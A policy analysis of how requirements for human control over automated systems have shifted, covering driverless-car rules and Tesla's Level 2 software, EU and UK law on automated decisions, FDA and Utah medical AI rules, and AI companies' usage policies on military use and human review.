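On June 24, 2026, the World Forum then adopted rules for cars that need no driver and give passengers no driving duties. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first international regulation for driverless systems. There are two parallel texts, a global technical regulation and a UN regulation, because countries belong to different treaties. The maker must run a safety management system, keep monitoring the cars after sale and show that the driving system can perform the entire driving task safely.

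The global regulation relies on a standard more than a bright line. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the maker presents a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough, instead of having to meet a single performance figure. Like other standards, this one could loosen without an amendment. But no single figure would cover every road and kind of crash, and a maker could design its system to do well on that figure alone.

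### Tesla and the upper edge of Level 2

A carmaker that wants its system to count as automated driving has to prove more and usually takes on more liability. If it keeps the system at Level 2, it can offer nearly the same experience while the driver stays responsible. Tesla introduced Autopilot in 2015 and began selling an option called "Full Self-Driving Capability" the next year. In letters to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in 2020 and 2021, Tesla's lawyers described the city-driving software as Level 2, which meant it did not need a state permit for autonomous vehicles. The software has improved a great deal since then. According to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), some owners now use it for 95% of their trips, but it is still a Level 2 system.

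Regulators had the most success with how Tesla named its driver-assistance systems. Tesla added "Supervised" to the name "Full Self-Driving" in 2024. In December 2025 the California DMV adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misled buyers and broke state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences for 30 days, but the DMV gave the company 60 days to stop using "Autopilot".

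Tesla could also have avoided the suspension by confirming that its cars could operate without active human monitoring, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). It therefore had to either use a name that fitted Level 2 or make a claim that would have taken its cars out of Level 2. Tesla replied that no customer had come forward to complain. It dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing, and the DMV announced in February 2026 that it would not suspend the licences. In Europe, Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" after Germany called the old name misleading, but American buyers still get "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" (Lambert, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, 2026).

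Driver monitoring has become stricter in some ways and looser in others. Early cars measured only force on the steering wheel, which owners could fake with a weight. Tesla began using a cabin camera to watch drivers in 2021. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars to add warnings and controls, after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, found Tesla's checks on Autopilot drivers too weak. NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024 but immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. During 2024 Tesla stopped requiring hands on the wheel as long as the camera detected that the driver was watching the road. In December 2025 Elon Musk, its chief executive, said that the latest version of the software would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. Most US states ban texting while driving, and drivers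 are not supervising the car while they read a message.

By 2026 some Tesla owners had stopped supervising the car altogether. An NBC News investigation found 43 videos of owners sleeping or paying no attention while the car drove, 17 of them from that year, and drivers in California had received 13 citations. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes how owners defeat the camera with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. One owner who sleeps while the system drives said that as it got better, "the taboo has fallen away". Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, asked the transportation secretary what the government would do. He also objected to a message that encouraged drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD", because it offers more automation to the people least able to supervise it.

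Tesla's advertising raises a similar problem. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, contrasts Musk's claim that the system makes older people safer with fine print that requires the 93-year-old in a Tesla advertisement to watch the road. An older driver with slow reactions may well be safer with the system, but someone who buys it because they can no longer drive well may not be able to supervise it well either.

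Tesla has also built a car, the Cybercab, that cannot be Level 2 because it has no pedals or steering wheel. Tesla began commercial service with a few Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit into how Tesla had certified that the cars met federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit could not have come first, because in the United States a carmaker certifies its own vehicles and the regulator checks afterwards.

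### How an exemption can become the rule

European regulators approve vehicles before sale. On April 10, 2026, RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's system for use in the Netherlands. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be able to take over immediately. A driver who is repeatedly inattentive temporarily loses access to the system. RDW says that a car with the system "is not self-driving" and that the European software differs from the American version.

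Regulation 171 did not allow everything that Tesla's system does, so RDW also used an exemption for new technology. Under Article 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the maker must present test results showing that the technology is at least as safe as the unmet rule requires. One country may grant a provisional approval, other countries may accept it, and the member states then vote on an approval for the whole Union. If they vote in favour, Article 40 requires the European Commission to propose amending the UN regulation to match.

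This is close to a slippery slope written into law, because an exception for one product creates a duty to propose changing the rule for everyone. ETSC argues that the vote will in effect decide whether hands-off driving with system-initiated manoeuvres becomes normal in European cities and on rural roads. It says this goes beyond even the amendments the UN body was preparing in Geneva.

The procedure has a sensible purpose, though, because without it carmakers could never test an idea that a rule's drafters had not imagined. The requirement of equal safety gives regulators a reason to refuse. The Commission is also required only to propose an amendment, which other countries in Geneva can reject.

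Earlier exemptions seem to have made this one easier to defend. RDW argued that approvals for advanced assistance were "not new", citing BMW's approval for hands-off motorway driving and a similar one Ford had obtained through Article 39. Both cover motorways, which have no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia then accepted the Dutch certificate without running their own tests, according to Popa, even though RDW's assessment is confidential at Tesla's request. By December nearly a dozen countries had approved the system.

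Under pressure from France, Germany and other governments, Tesla tightened its driver monitoring. It also reduced how far above the speed limit drivers could set the car to go, from 50% to 10%, as reported in Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Even 10% was looser than the 2024 text of Regulation 171, which did not let drivers set a default speed above the limit at all.

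### California's three permits

California authorises automated driving in stages. Since 2014 a company has needed a permit to test autonomous cars with a trained driver behind the wheel. In 2018 the Department of Motor Vehicles added a permit for testing without a driver and another for deployment, which means use by the public. To test without a driver, a company must certify that its cars are Level 4 or 5, keep a communication link to a remote operator and give police and fire crews a plan for dealing with the cars. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's utilities commission.

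Some of these conditions are specific enough that a company can fail them, and the DMV judges whether a company has met them. But the 2018 rules set no maximum crash rate or minimum distance, so deciding whether a car was safe enough still required judgment. At the end of 2025, Tesla held only the permit for testing with a driver.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, went up all the stages and then back down. In August 2023 the utilities commission let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet. On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over.

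On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits but let it keep its permit to test with a driver. The DMV said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had at first shown officials video only up to the initial stop. Cruise disputed this account, but in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false crash report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

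The suspension put a human back behind the wheel without a new law, because the permit rules already gave the DMV that power. The company also still had test drivers to do the job. A carmaker that has sold two million cars with hands-off software would find it harder to return to hands-on driving, because its customers have paid for the feature and are used to it.

### Crashes and miles

The safety figures are hard to compare because many lack a useful denominator. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights. The reports involved 14 crashes and 23 injured people, according to a Xinhua report in Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). That is about one report for every 50,000 cars, but it doesn't measure the risk of using the system, because many of those owners rarely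 or never switched it on and many violations go unreported. The 43 videos of inattentive drivers also lack a denominator, so they prove that people can defeat the monitoring but can't be used to estimate how many do.

A crash with the system engaged is also not necessarily the system's fault. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deaths in such crashes in federal filings, but the records are heavily redacted. In another case, a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

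The Dutch approval followed 18 months of testing and drew on 1.6 million kilometres of European driving, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026). That distance is enough to find common faults but not to show that the system prevents deaths. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so ordinary drivers would average less than 0.01 deaths over that distance. According to ETSC, Reuters reported in June that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. In response to questions in parliament, RDW said that it had collected its own data and was still monitoring the system on the road.

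Crash rates are more reliable for driverless fleets because their operators record every mile. When Cruise recalled its 950 cars in November 2023, it estimated that a fault like the one in the October crash could cause a serious collision once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The whole fleet had driven about five million miles without a driver, so testing alone would probably not have revealed the fault. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, studied 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. This is strong evidence for letting its cars drive alone, but California gave Waymo a deployment permit in 2021, before such data existed.

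### Planned, justified or eroded?

The table applies the questions about direction, planning and evidence to the main changes.

| Change | Direction | Conditions fixed in advance? | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 limit raised to 130 km/h (2022) | Same duty at higher speed | No | Hardly any customer use |
| First version of Regulation 171 (2024) | Wider use, stricter monitoring | No | Known limits of Regulation 79 |
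| Hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres on motorways (2025) | Looser | No, though the text left space for them | Hardly any use of Regulation 171 |
| Dutch approval of Tesla (2026) | Looser | Yes, equal safety | 18 months of tests, with a confidential assessment |
| California permits for Cruise and Waymo | Looser in stages | Yes, partly | Test records, with no required crash rate |
| Suspension of Cruise (2023) | Tighter | Yes, the rules allowed it | A crash and a disputed video |
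| Tesla's hands-off monitoring in the US (2024) | Looser | No | A company decision |

California planned its permit steps in advance, and the Cruise case shows that the state could also reverse them. The amendments to Regulation 171 were planned in a weaker sense. Readers of the 2024 text could see from its reserved paragraphs where rules for hands-off driving would go, so the people who accepted that version were not deceived. But the text did not specify what evidence would justify filling those paragraphs, and the World Forum filled them before the first version could have produced much evidence. If poor results could not have stopped the amendment, it did not depend on what regulators learned from the first version.

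The strongest case for step-by-step erosion is therefore inside Level 2. Drivers first had to hold the wheel and start every lane change, then could confirm changes the system proposed, and now only have to watch on motorways. There are also documented links between the steps. UNECE justified Regulation 171 by the limits of Regulation 79, RDW pointed to the BMW and Ford approvals, and under Article 40 a successful exemption becomes a proposed amendment. However, carmakers were asking for most of these changes by 2021, and sensors and software improved throughout. That demand and technology might have produced hands-off driving even if regulators had never allowed the intermediate stages.

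Eye tracking makes it harder to tell whether human control has declined. A driver with hands off the wheel and eyes on the road may have more control than one who rests a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, and Regulation 79 did little to prevent the phone use. Requiring eyes on the road instead of hands on the wheel might even have increased human control if the cameras worked perfectly, but UNECE concedes that current monitoring cannot directly detect a driver whose mind has wandered. UNECE also expects drivers to supervise less as systems improve.

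The law still distinguishes Level 2 from Level 3. No regulator has let a Level 2 driver stop watching the road, and California punished a carmaker for a product name that suggested otherwise. In practice the distinction has blurred, because a Level 2 car can now do almost everything an automated one does. The remaining difference is that the driver must keep watching, a duty drivers find increasingly hard to take seriously.

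EU member states are due to vote on Tesla's system on December 15, 2026, and France has said it will vote in favour. For approval, at least 15 of the 27 states, representing 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour. A rejection would cancel existing national approvals in the Netherlands and other countries, including countries that relied on the Dutch tests.

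## What happened to the line between assisted and automated decisions about people?

When a bank refuses a loan or an employer rejects an application, European law distinguishes decisions a person makes with a computer's help from those a computer makes alone. The applicant usually cannot see which happened. Since 2023, the EU's highest court has tightened this rule, Britain has loosened its version, and the European Commission has proposed loosening the EU's. American medicine draws a similar line between software that advises a doctor and software that acts by itself, and the US regulator moved that line in January 2026.

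### The trouble with "solely"

Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive gave people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based "solely" on automated processing that evaluated, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. The European Commission had warned in 1992 that human decision-makers may give a computer's result too much weight because it looks objective, and so abdicate their responsibility.

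The worry was that a human would be present but defer to the machine, yet the article covered only decisions made without a human. A company could therefore try to escape the rule by having an employee click "confirm". Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, kept the word "solely" and so left the same loophole. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, a page from Britain's data protection regulator, says that a solely automated decision must have "no human involvement". Taken literally, this guidance could make the loophole worse, because a single click by an employee would be enough to avoid the rule.

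Regulators responded by judging human involvement by what the reviewer does. In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. British guidance is similar. According to Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems*, reviewers must actively check a recommendation, weigh it up and consider additional factors.

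This turned what looked like a bright-line rule into a standard that courts can disagree about. Uber told Dutch courts that its employees had examined the cases of drivers whose accounts it closed for suspected fraud. A district court accepted in 2021 that these decisions were not solely automated. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, because Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic.

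The standard is also hard to enforce from outside. A reviewer who handles 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which may be enough for a simple case but far too little for a disputed one. A rejected applicant will not know how long the reviewer spent, and experiments give little reason to assume that reviewers catch machine errors.

### SCHUFA and the score behind the decision

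In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a different way of avoiding the rule. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt and sells the score to banks and shops. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score and delete information she thought was wrong. SCHUFA described in general terms how it calculates scores but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that only its customers made decisions about people.

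On that view, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA, which only produced a score, and might not apply to the bank either, since an employee there made the decision. The applicant could demand an explanation of the score from the bank, but the bank didn't have one.

The court closed this gap on December 7, 2023. It held that producing the score is an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It gave "decision" a broad meaning because a narrow one would let companies get around the rule by splitting the work between them. The court also settled an old argument by holding that Article 22 is in principle a prohibition rather than a right that people must invoke, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

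Weapons policy has the same problem when software draws up a list of targets and a person approves it. The judgment treats the author of the list as a decision-maker if the person approving it mostly follows it. The court clearly tightened the rule without any change to the text.

The court's reasoning could extend the rule to fraud scores, tenant scores and rankings of job applicants, because an employee of another company often makes the final decision in those cases too. But companies can dispute whether a decision "draws strongly" on a score. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers regard its score as important but not usually decisive on its own. Lenders now have a reason to say this whether or not it is true, and checking would require comparing their decisions with the scores. If a bank refuses 98% of applicants below some score and accepts nearly everyone above it, there is little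 reason to believe its claim that it weighs other factors.

### Britain replaces the prohibition

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU. In 2021 a government taskforce recommended abolishing it, and ministers consulted the public on the idea. Most respondents were opposed, so the government decided to rewrite the article instead. Its bill failed to pass before the 2024 election, but the next government, from the other main party, put similar provisions into the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. They took full effect on February 5, 2026.

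| Subject | Old Article 22 | New Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Default for serious, solely automated decisions | Prohibited, except under a contract, a law or explicit consent | Allowed, with safeguards |
| Decisions using sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity | Prohibited, with narrow exceptions | Still prohibited, with narrow exceptions |
| Meaning of "solely" | No definition in the article | "No meaningful human involvement" |
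| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view and a right to contest | The same, plus information about the decision |
| Ministers' power over definitions | None | Can declare what counts as meaningful involvement, if Parliament approves |

Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO's summary that the rules went from a "prohibition with exceptions" to a "right of challenge with safeguards". A British lender that uses no sensitive data can now let software refuse loans without showing that automation is necessary for the contract. It must tell applicants about the decision and provide a human if they ask for one, which in effect moves human involvement from before the decision to after it.

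Britain made the line between assisted and automated decisions firmer at the same time as it weakened the consequence of crossing it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says that the regulator had always required more than a "rubber stamp", but this requirement is now in the statute. Anyone judging whether a human was meaningfully involved must also consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

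The new default does not cover sensitive data. A solely automated decision that uses such data requires either explicit consent for all the data involved, or both a basis in contract or law and a substantial public interest. Companies also cannot make solely automated decisions if they process the data under the Act's new "recognised legitimate interests", which cover purposes such as preventing crime.

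The Act requires human involvement to be real for everyone except the intelligence services, which face a much weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process contains no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened but never looked at the case.

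The police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation or national security, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. They must do this even if the person never asks, so it protects people from unnoticed errors better than the ordinary rule does.

Ministers' new power over definitions is the most likely route to step-by-step erosion in Britain. A minister could declare that a reviewer who sees ten applications at once is meaningfully involved, and a successor could raise the number to 50. Parliament must approve each regulation, but it cannot amend them and rarely rejects one. Ministers could also use the power to tighten the rule, for instance by declaring that a review of less than a minute never counts. They have less power over the Act's four safeguards, which they can add to but not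 remove.

### Was the British change erosion?

Critics of the British change point out that a right to challenge a decision helps only people who know that a machine made it, and there is evidence that many will not. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many who automate recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions", often without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. If software rejects 800 of 1,000 applicants and a manager interviews some of the other 200, the manager may think of the process as human, even though software alone rejected the 800. An employer who does not realise this will not tell those 800 applicants that they can ask for a review.

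All of these conversations took place before the new rules took full effect, so recruiters had already let human involvement lapse while a prohibition was still in place. Supporters of the change can fairly say that the old rule protected fewer people than its text suggested, and that companies might obey a clear duty to inform and review more often than a ban they did not understand. Chambers' *What did the UK mean by smart data use* similarly notes that many of the companies that lobbied for change did not realise automated decisions were already legal, with human oversight in some circumstances.

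The other argument for the change is that a reviewer who always agrees with the software adds a salary for the company and a delay for the applicant without improving any decisions. Some people would rather have an openly automated decision with a proper appeal than a nominal human reviewer in every case. They have the multi-peaked preferences that Volokh describes, because they consider the nominal reviewer the worst option. A defender of the old rule would answer that the remedy is a better reviewer, and that an appeal can be just as nominal as a review.

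The answers to the four questions are mixed. The baseline was a prohibition in the text but weaker in practice. The default became looser, but the definition and the duty to inform became stricter. Parliament set no conditions in advance, such as an error rate that lenders' software had to meet, so this was not staged authorisation.

The record does not show that an earlier relaxation led to this one. The taskforce, business lobbying and Brexit are better explanations. The proposal to abolish Article 22 may also have helped, because rewriting the article looks moderate compared with abolishing it. However, the EU lets personal data flow freely to Britain only while it judges British protection adequate, and Mondaq's *UK data protection and privacy reform goes live* reports that concern about keeping this status prevented a more sweeping overhaul.

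The change is also recent, and it does not apply to decisions made before February 5, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO published draft guidance in March 2026, but in its November 13 report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), it still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Companies have therefore worked under the new default for most of a year without the regulator's final guidance on what "meaningful" requires.

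### The EU's Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. It would have reworded Article 22 to list the conditions under which companies may make solely automated decisions, instead of beginning with a person's right. The Commission relaxed the exception for contracts and left the others unchanged.

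That exception applies if an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. Regulators had read this narrowly, treating automation as unnecessary if a company could reach its aim by a less intrusive method. A human decision is often such a method. Under the Commission's text, automation could be necessary even if a human could make the same decision.

The argument for the new reading is that, under the strict one, the exception would almost never apply. A human could assess nearly any loan application, given enough time and staff, so almost no automated loan decision would be necessary. But the new reading is much looser. If the availability of a human is irrelevant, "necessary" may come to mean "convenient for the lender". Under the accompanying recital, an explanatory passage that guides courts, companies should choose the less intrusive of several equally effective automated methods,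 but the comparison does not include assessment by a human.

EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, warned that the change would weaken "one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards". Several member states also objected, and the Council, which represents their governments, restored the article's structure. In an April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Council's presidency said the compromise "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". EDRi had welcomed an earlier draft for the same reason in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

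The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised draft from May, keeps the easier test for contracts in the recital. Under that test, a company is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could make it. The visible part of the proposal failed and a less visible part survived, as would happen if people tolerate small changes. But the negotiators did not overlook the recital, since they had it in front of them and the presidency's note described it openly. A recital also cannot override the article, and the Court of Justice may read "necessary" more strictly than the drafters would like.

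None of this is law yet. The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has one too. Parliament had none four days later, Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Duball's November 23 article, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, quoted Michael McGrath, the responsible commissioner, as saying that simplification "does not mean deregulation". On Article 22, his claim is roughly true of the Council's draft but less true of the Commission's.

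This would be a loosening without conditions fixed in advance. The Commission gave legal certainty as its reason and did not present data showing that lenders' software had become reliable enough to need fewer humans. There is also little sign of step-by-step erosion, since the last important change before it, *SCHUFA*, tightened the rule. That tightening may even have encouraged the loosening, because once the court had extended the prohibition to scores, more companies had a reason to want a wider exception.

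### A later date for human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems, including many that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

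These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), lawmakers separated this proposal from the GDPR changes so they could act before the August deadline. By late March the Council and the Parliament had both adopted positions in favour of fixed later dates: December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those in products.

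A delay of 16 months takes away no control that anyone was exercising, because the duties had never applied, but people would get less oversight than legislators promised in the 2024 law. The delay also has a lasting effect, because each month lets more systems qualify for an exemption. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Public authorities' systems must still comply by 2030, but a private employer could keep using an older screening tool for years.

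The Commission has a good case that companies cannot meet a standard nobody has written. A second postponement would be harder to defend with that argument, and it would look more like erosion if its supporters argued that the first one had done no harm.

### Can the doctor check the software?

US law on medical software draws a similar line to Article 22, but bases it on the software's design. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, and so is not regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a professional. The fourth condition, which concerns human control, is that the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently,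 so that the software's maker does not intend them to rely primarily on that recommendation.

The fourth condition improves on "solely" because clicking to approve a recommendation does not satisfy it. Software that does not show its reasoning is a device even if a doctor signs every order. But the condition requires only that doctors be able to review the explanation, not that they read it.

In September 2022 the FDA published guidance in which it interpreted the exemption narrowly. Software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment, rather than a set of options, generally counted as a device, as did software for urgent decisions, such as sepsis warnings. The FDA cited automation bias as a reason, since a doctor in a hurry tends to follow the software. Software companies objected that Congress had not put these limits in the Act, and in 2023 a coalition of them petitioned the agency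 to withdraw the guidance.

The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on January 6, 2026. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The doctor must still be able to review the basis for the advice, and urgency still counts against an exemption because it leaves too little time for that review.

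A sensible argument for the change is that the old guidance gave companies a reason to pad the list with worse choices when a patient's allergies ruled out every suitable antibiotic but one. But in practice, the software will often determine that only one option is appropriate. A doctor who sees only one antibiotic, rather than a list that makes the choice obvious, may not ask what the software excluded.

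Whether this counts as erosion depends on the baseline. The new version is looser than the 2022 guidance, but compared with the 2016 Act, it may only remove a restriction that the FDA had added. The fourth condition is the same in all three, so the statutory boundary has held while the agency has widened what it tolerates. The agency did not set the conditions for this change in advance. The companies' objections, which date from the first version, explain the change better than any momentum from an earlier relaxation. A decision not to enforce is formally easy to reverse, but hospitals that have built their routines around the software would resist.

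### Assistive, augmentative, autonomous

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, sorts medical AI into three classes. The classes took effect in 2022 as an appendix to its billing codes.

| Class | What the software does | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data without drawing conclusions | Interprets the data and reports |
| Augmentative | Analyses or measures data to give a clinically meaningful result | Interprets the result and reports |
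| Autonomous, level I | Draws conclusions and offers options | Acts to carry one out |
| Autonomous, level II | Starts diagnosis or treatment, with an alert and a chance to override | May override, and sometimes has to act |
| Autonomous, level III | Starts treatment | Must take the initiative to object |

"Autonomous" has a broader meaning here than in most policies. At level I a human is still in the loop for treatment, because nothing happens until a doctor acts. At levels II and III the doctor is at most on the loop. The classes describe what a doctor contributes so that insurers can decide what to pay for. They do not authorize any product to operate, and a product's move from one class to another would not by itself show that a regulator had loosened a rule.

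An early autonomous product shows how loosening human control can be justified. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist reading the image. Its makers tested it on 900 patients in primary care clinics. They had decided beforehand that it must detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It achieved 87% and 91%. A bad result would have counted against authorisation, so the evidence was a real reason to loosen control. The software's task was also narrow, and it referred patients to a specialist instead of treating them.

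### Prescriptions without a doctor's approval

Utah went further in January 2026, when it announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. A state office can suspend some rules for a company during a supervised trial. Doctronic's trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention disorders and injections. The software asks the patient about symptoms and other medicines, and passes uncertain cases to a doctor. Otherwise it sends the renewal to a pharmacy without a doctor's approval. A doctor wrote the original prescription, and a pharmacist still fills the renewal.

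Under the plan, human doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software acts alone in that class. This is much closer to staged authorisation than the British or European changes are. However, 250 checks can easily miss rare mistakes. If the doctors found no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the usual statistical rule, which would mean 1,200 serious errors over 100,000 renewals. A complete condition would also need to set the error rate at which the software fails and the doctors keep checking.

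Doctronic supported its case with 500 urgent-care consultations in which its treatment plan matched the doctors' 99.2% of the time. That is impressive, but renewing a prescription is a different task from urgent care. The danger in a renewal is usually something that has changed since the last prescription, such as a pregnancy or failing kidneys, which the patient may not know about or mention. The AMA's chief executive warned that AI without a doctor's input poses serious risks to patients.

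Supporters reply that the trial should be compared with current practice. Patients who cannot get an appointment may stop taking their medicine, and a busy doctor may approve a routine renewal without looking at the record. If such approvals are common, the trial removes less human control than it seems, and it might catch drug interactions that a hurried doctor misses. The results could settle some of this if Utah compares them with those of ordinary renewals and counts the harm from missed doses as well as from wrong ones.

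If the trial goes well, other companies will probably ask for the same permission, and for drugs left off the first list. Adding drugs because there is good evidence for each one would be learning, but requests that rely mainly on Doctronic's permission would suggest a slippery slope. Demand for automated prescribing also predates the trial. A year earlier, Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced a bill in Congress to let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA approved it. He had proposed the same thing in 2023, so a later push for wider powers would not be enough to show that Utah had caused it.

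## What happened to human approval in AI companies' policies and agent products?

AI companies set their own rules on human control and can change them without a vote or public consultation. They specify which uses need a human in their usage policies, and they decide how often the software stops and waits for one through their products' default settings. Both have mostly loosened since 2024. The main exception is Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which kept a limit on autonomous weapons even after the Pentagon blacklisted the company.

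### Military bans and exemptions

In January 2024, OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. It said some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

Google adopted its ban earlier, in 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The AI principles it published that year listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons. In February 2025 it deleted the list. In its new principles, Google instead promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law and human rights.

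Google and OpenAI each dropped a ban in one step. Neither moved from one tier of human control to another, because neither ban had depended on what a human operator did. Google replaced its ban on building weapons, which outsiders could often check, with a standard of "appropriate" oversight, which they cannot easily check. Once a company accepts military customers, it has to decide how much human control to require of them. OpenAI could hardly have signed a classified Pentagon contract in 2026 under its old policy. But it could have dropped the ban then, so the earlier change may not have made much difference.

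Anthropic's change looks more like step-by-step erosion than OpenAI's or Google's, because it loosened its rules in smaller steps, with growing exemptions for government users. Its general policy prohibits using Claude to design or develop weapons. In June 2024 it announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but it kept the bans on weapons and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

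The companies also have rules for high-stakes decisions about people. In its 2024 policy, OpenAI told developers not to automate such decisions in areas like credit, employment and housing. Since October 2025 it has prohibited automating them "without human review", so the rule now explicitly depends on whether a human reviews the decision. Anthropic requires a qualified professional to review Claude's output in fields such as law and medicine before it reaches a consumer, but in 2025 it specified that this does not apply to dealings between businesses. Neither company sets a minimum length or depth for the review, so a reviewer who quickly clicks "approve" might satisfy either rule.

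### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

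Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making it more reliable. According to Fortune (2026), he also thought Congress should ultimately set the limits, because a private company could not keep deciding such questions for long.

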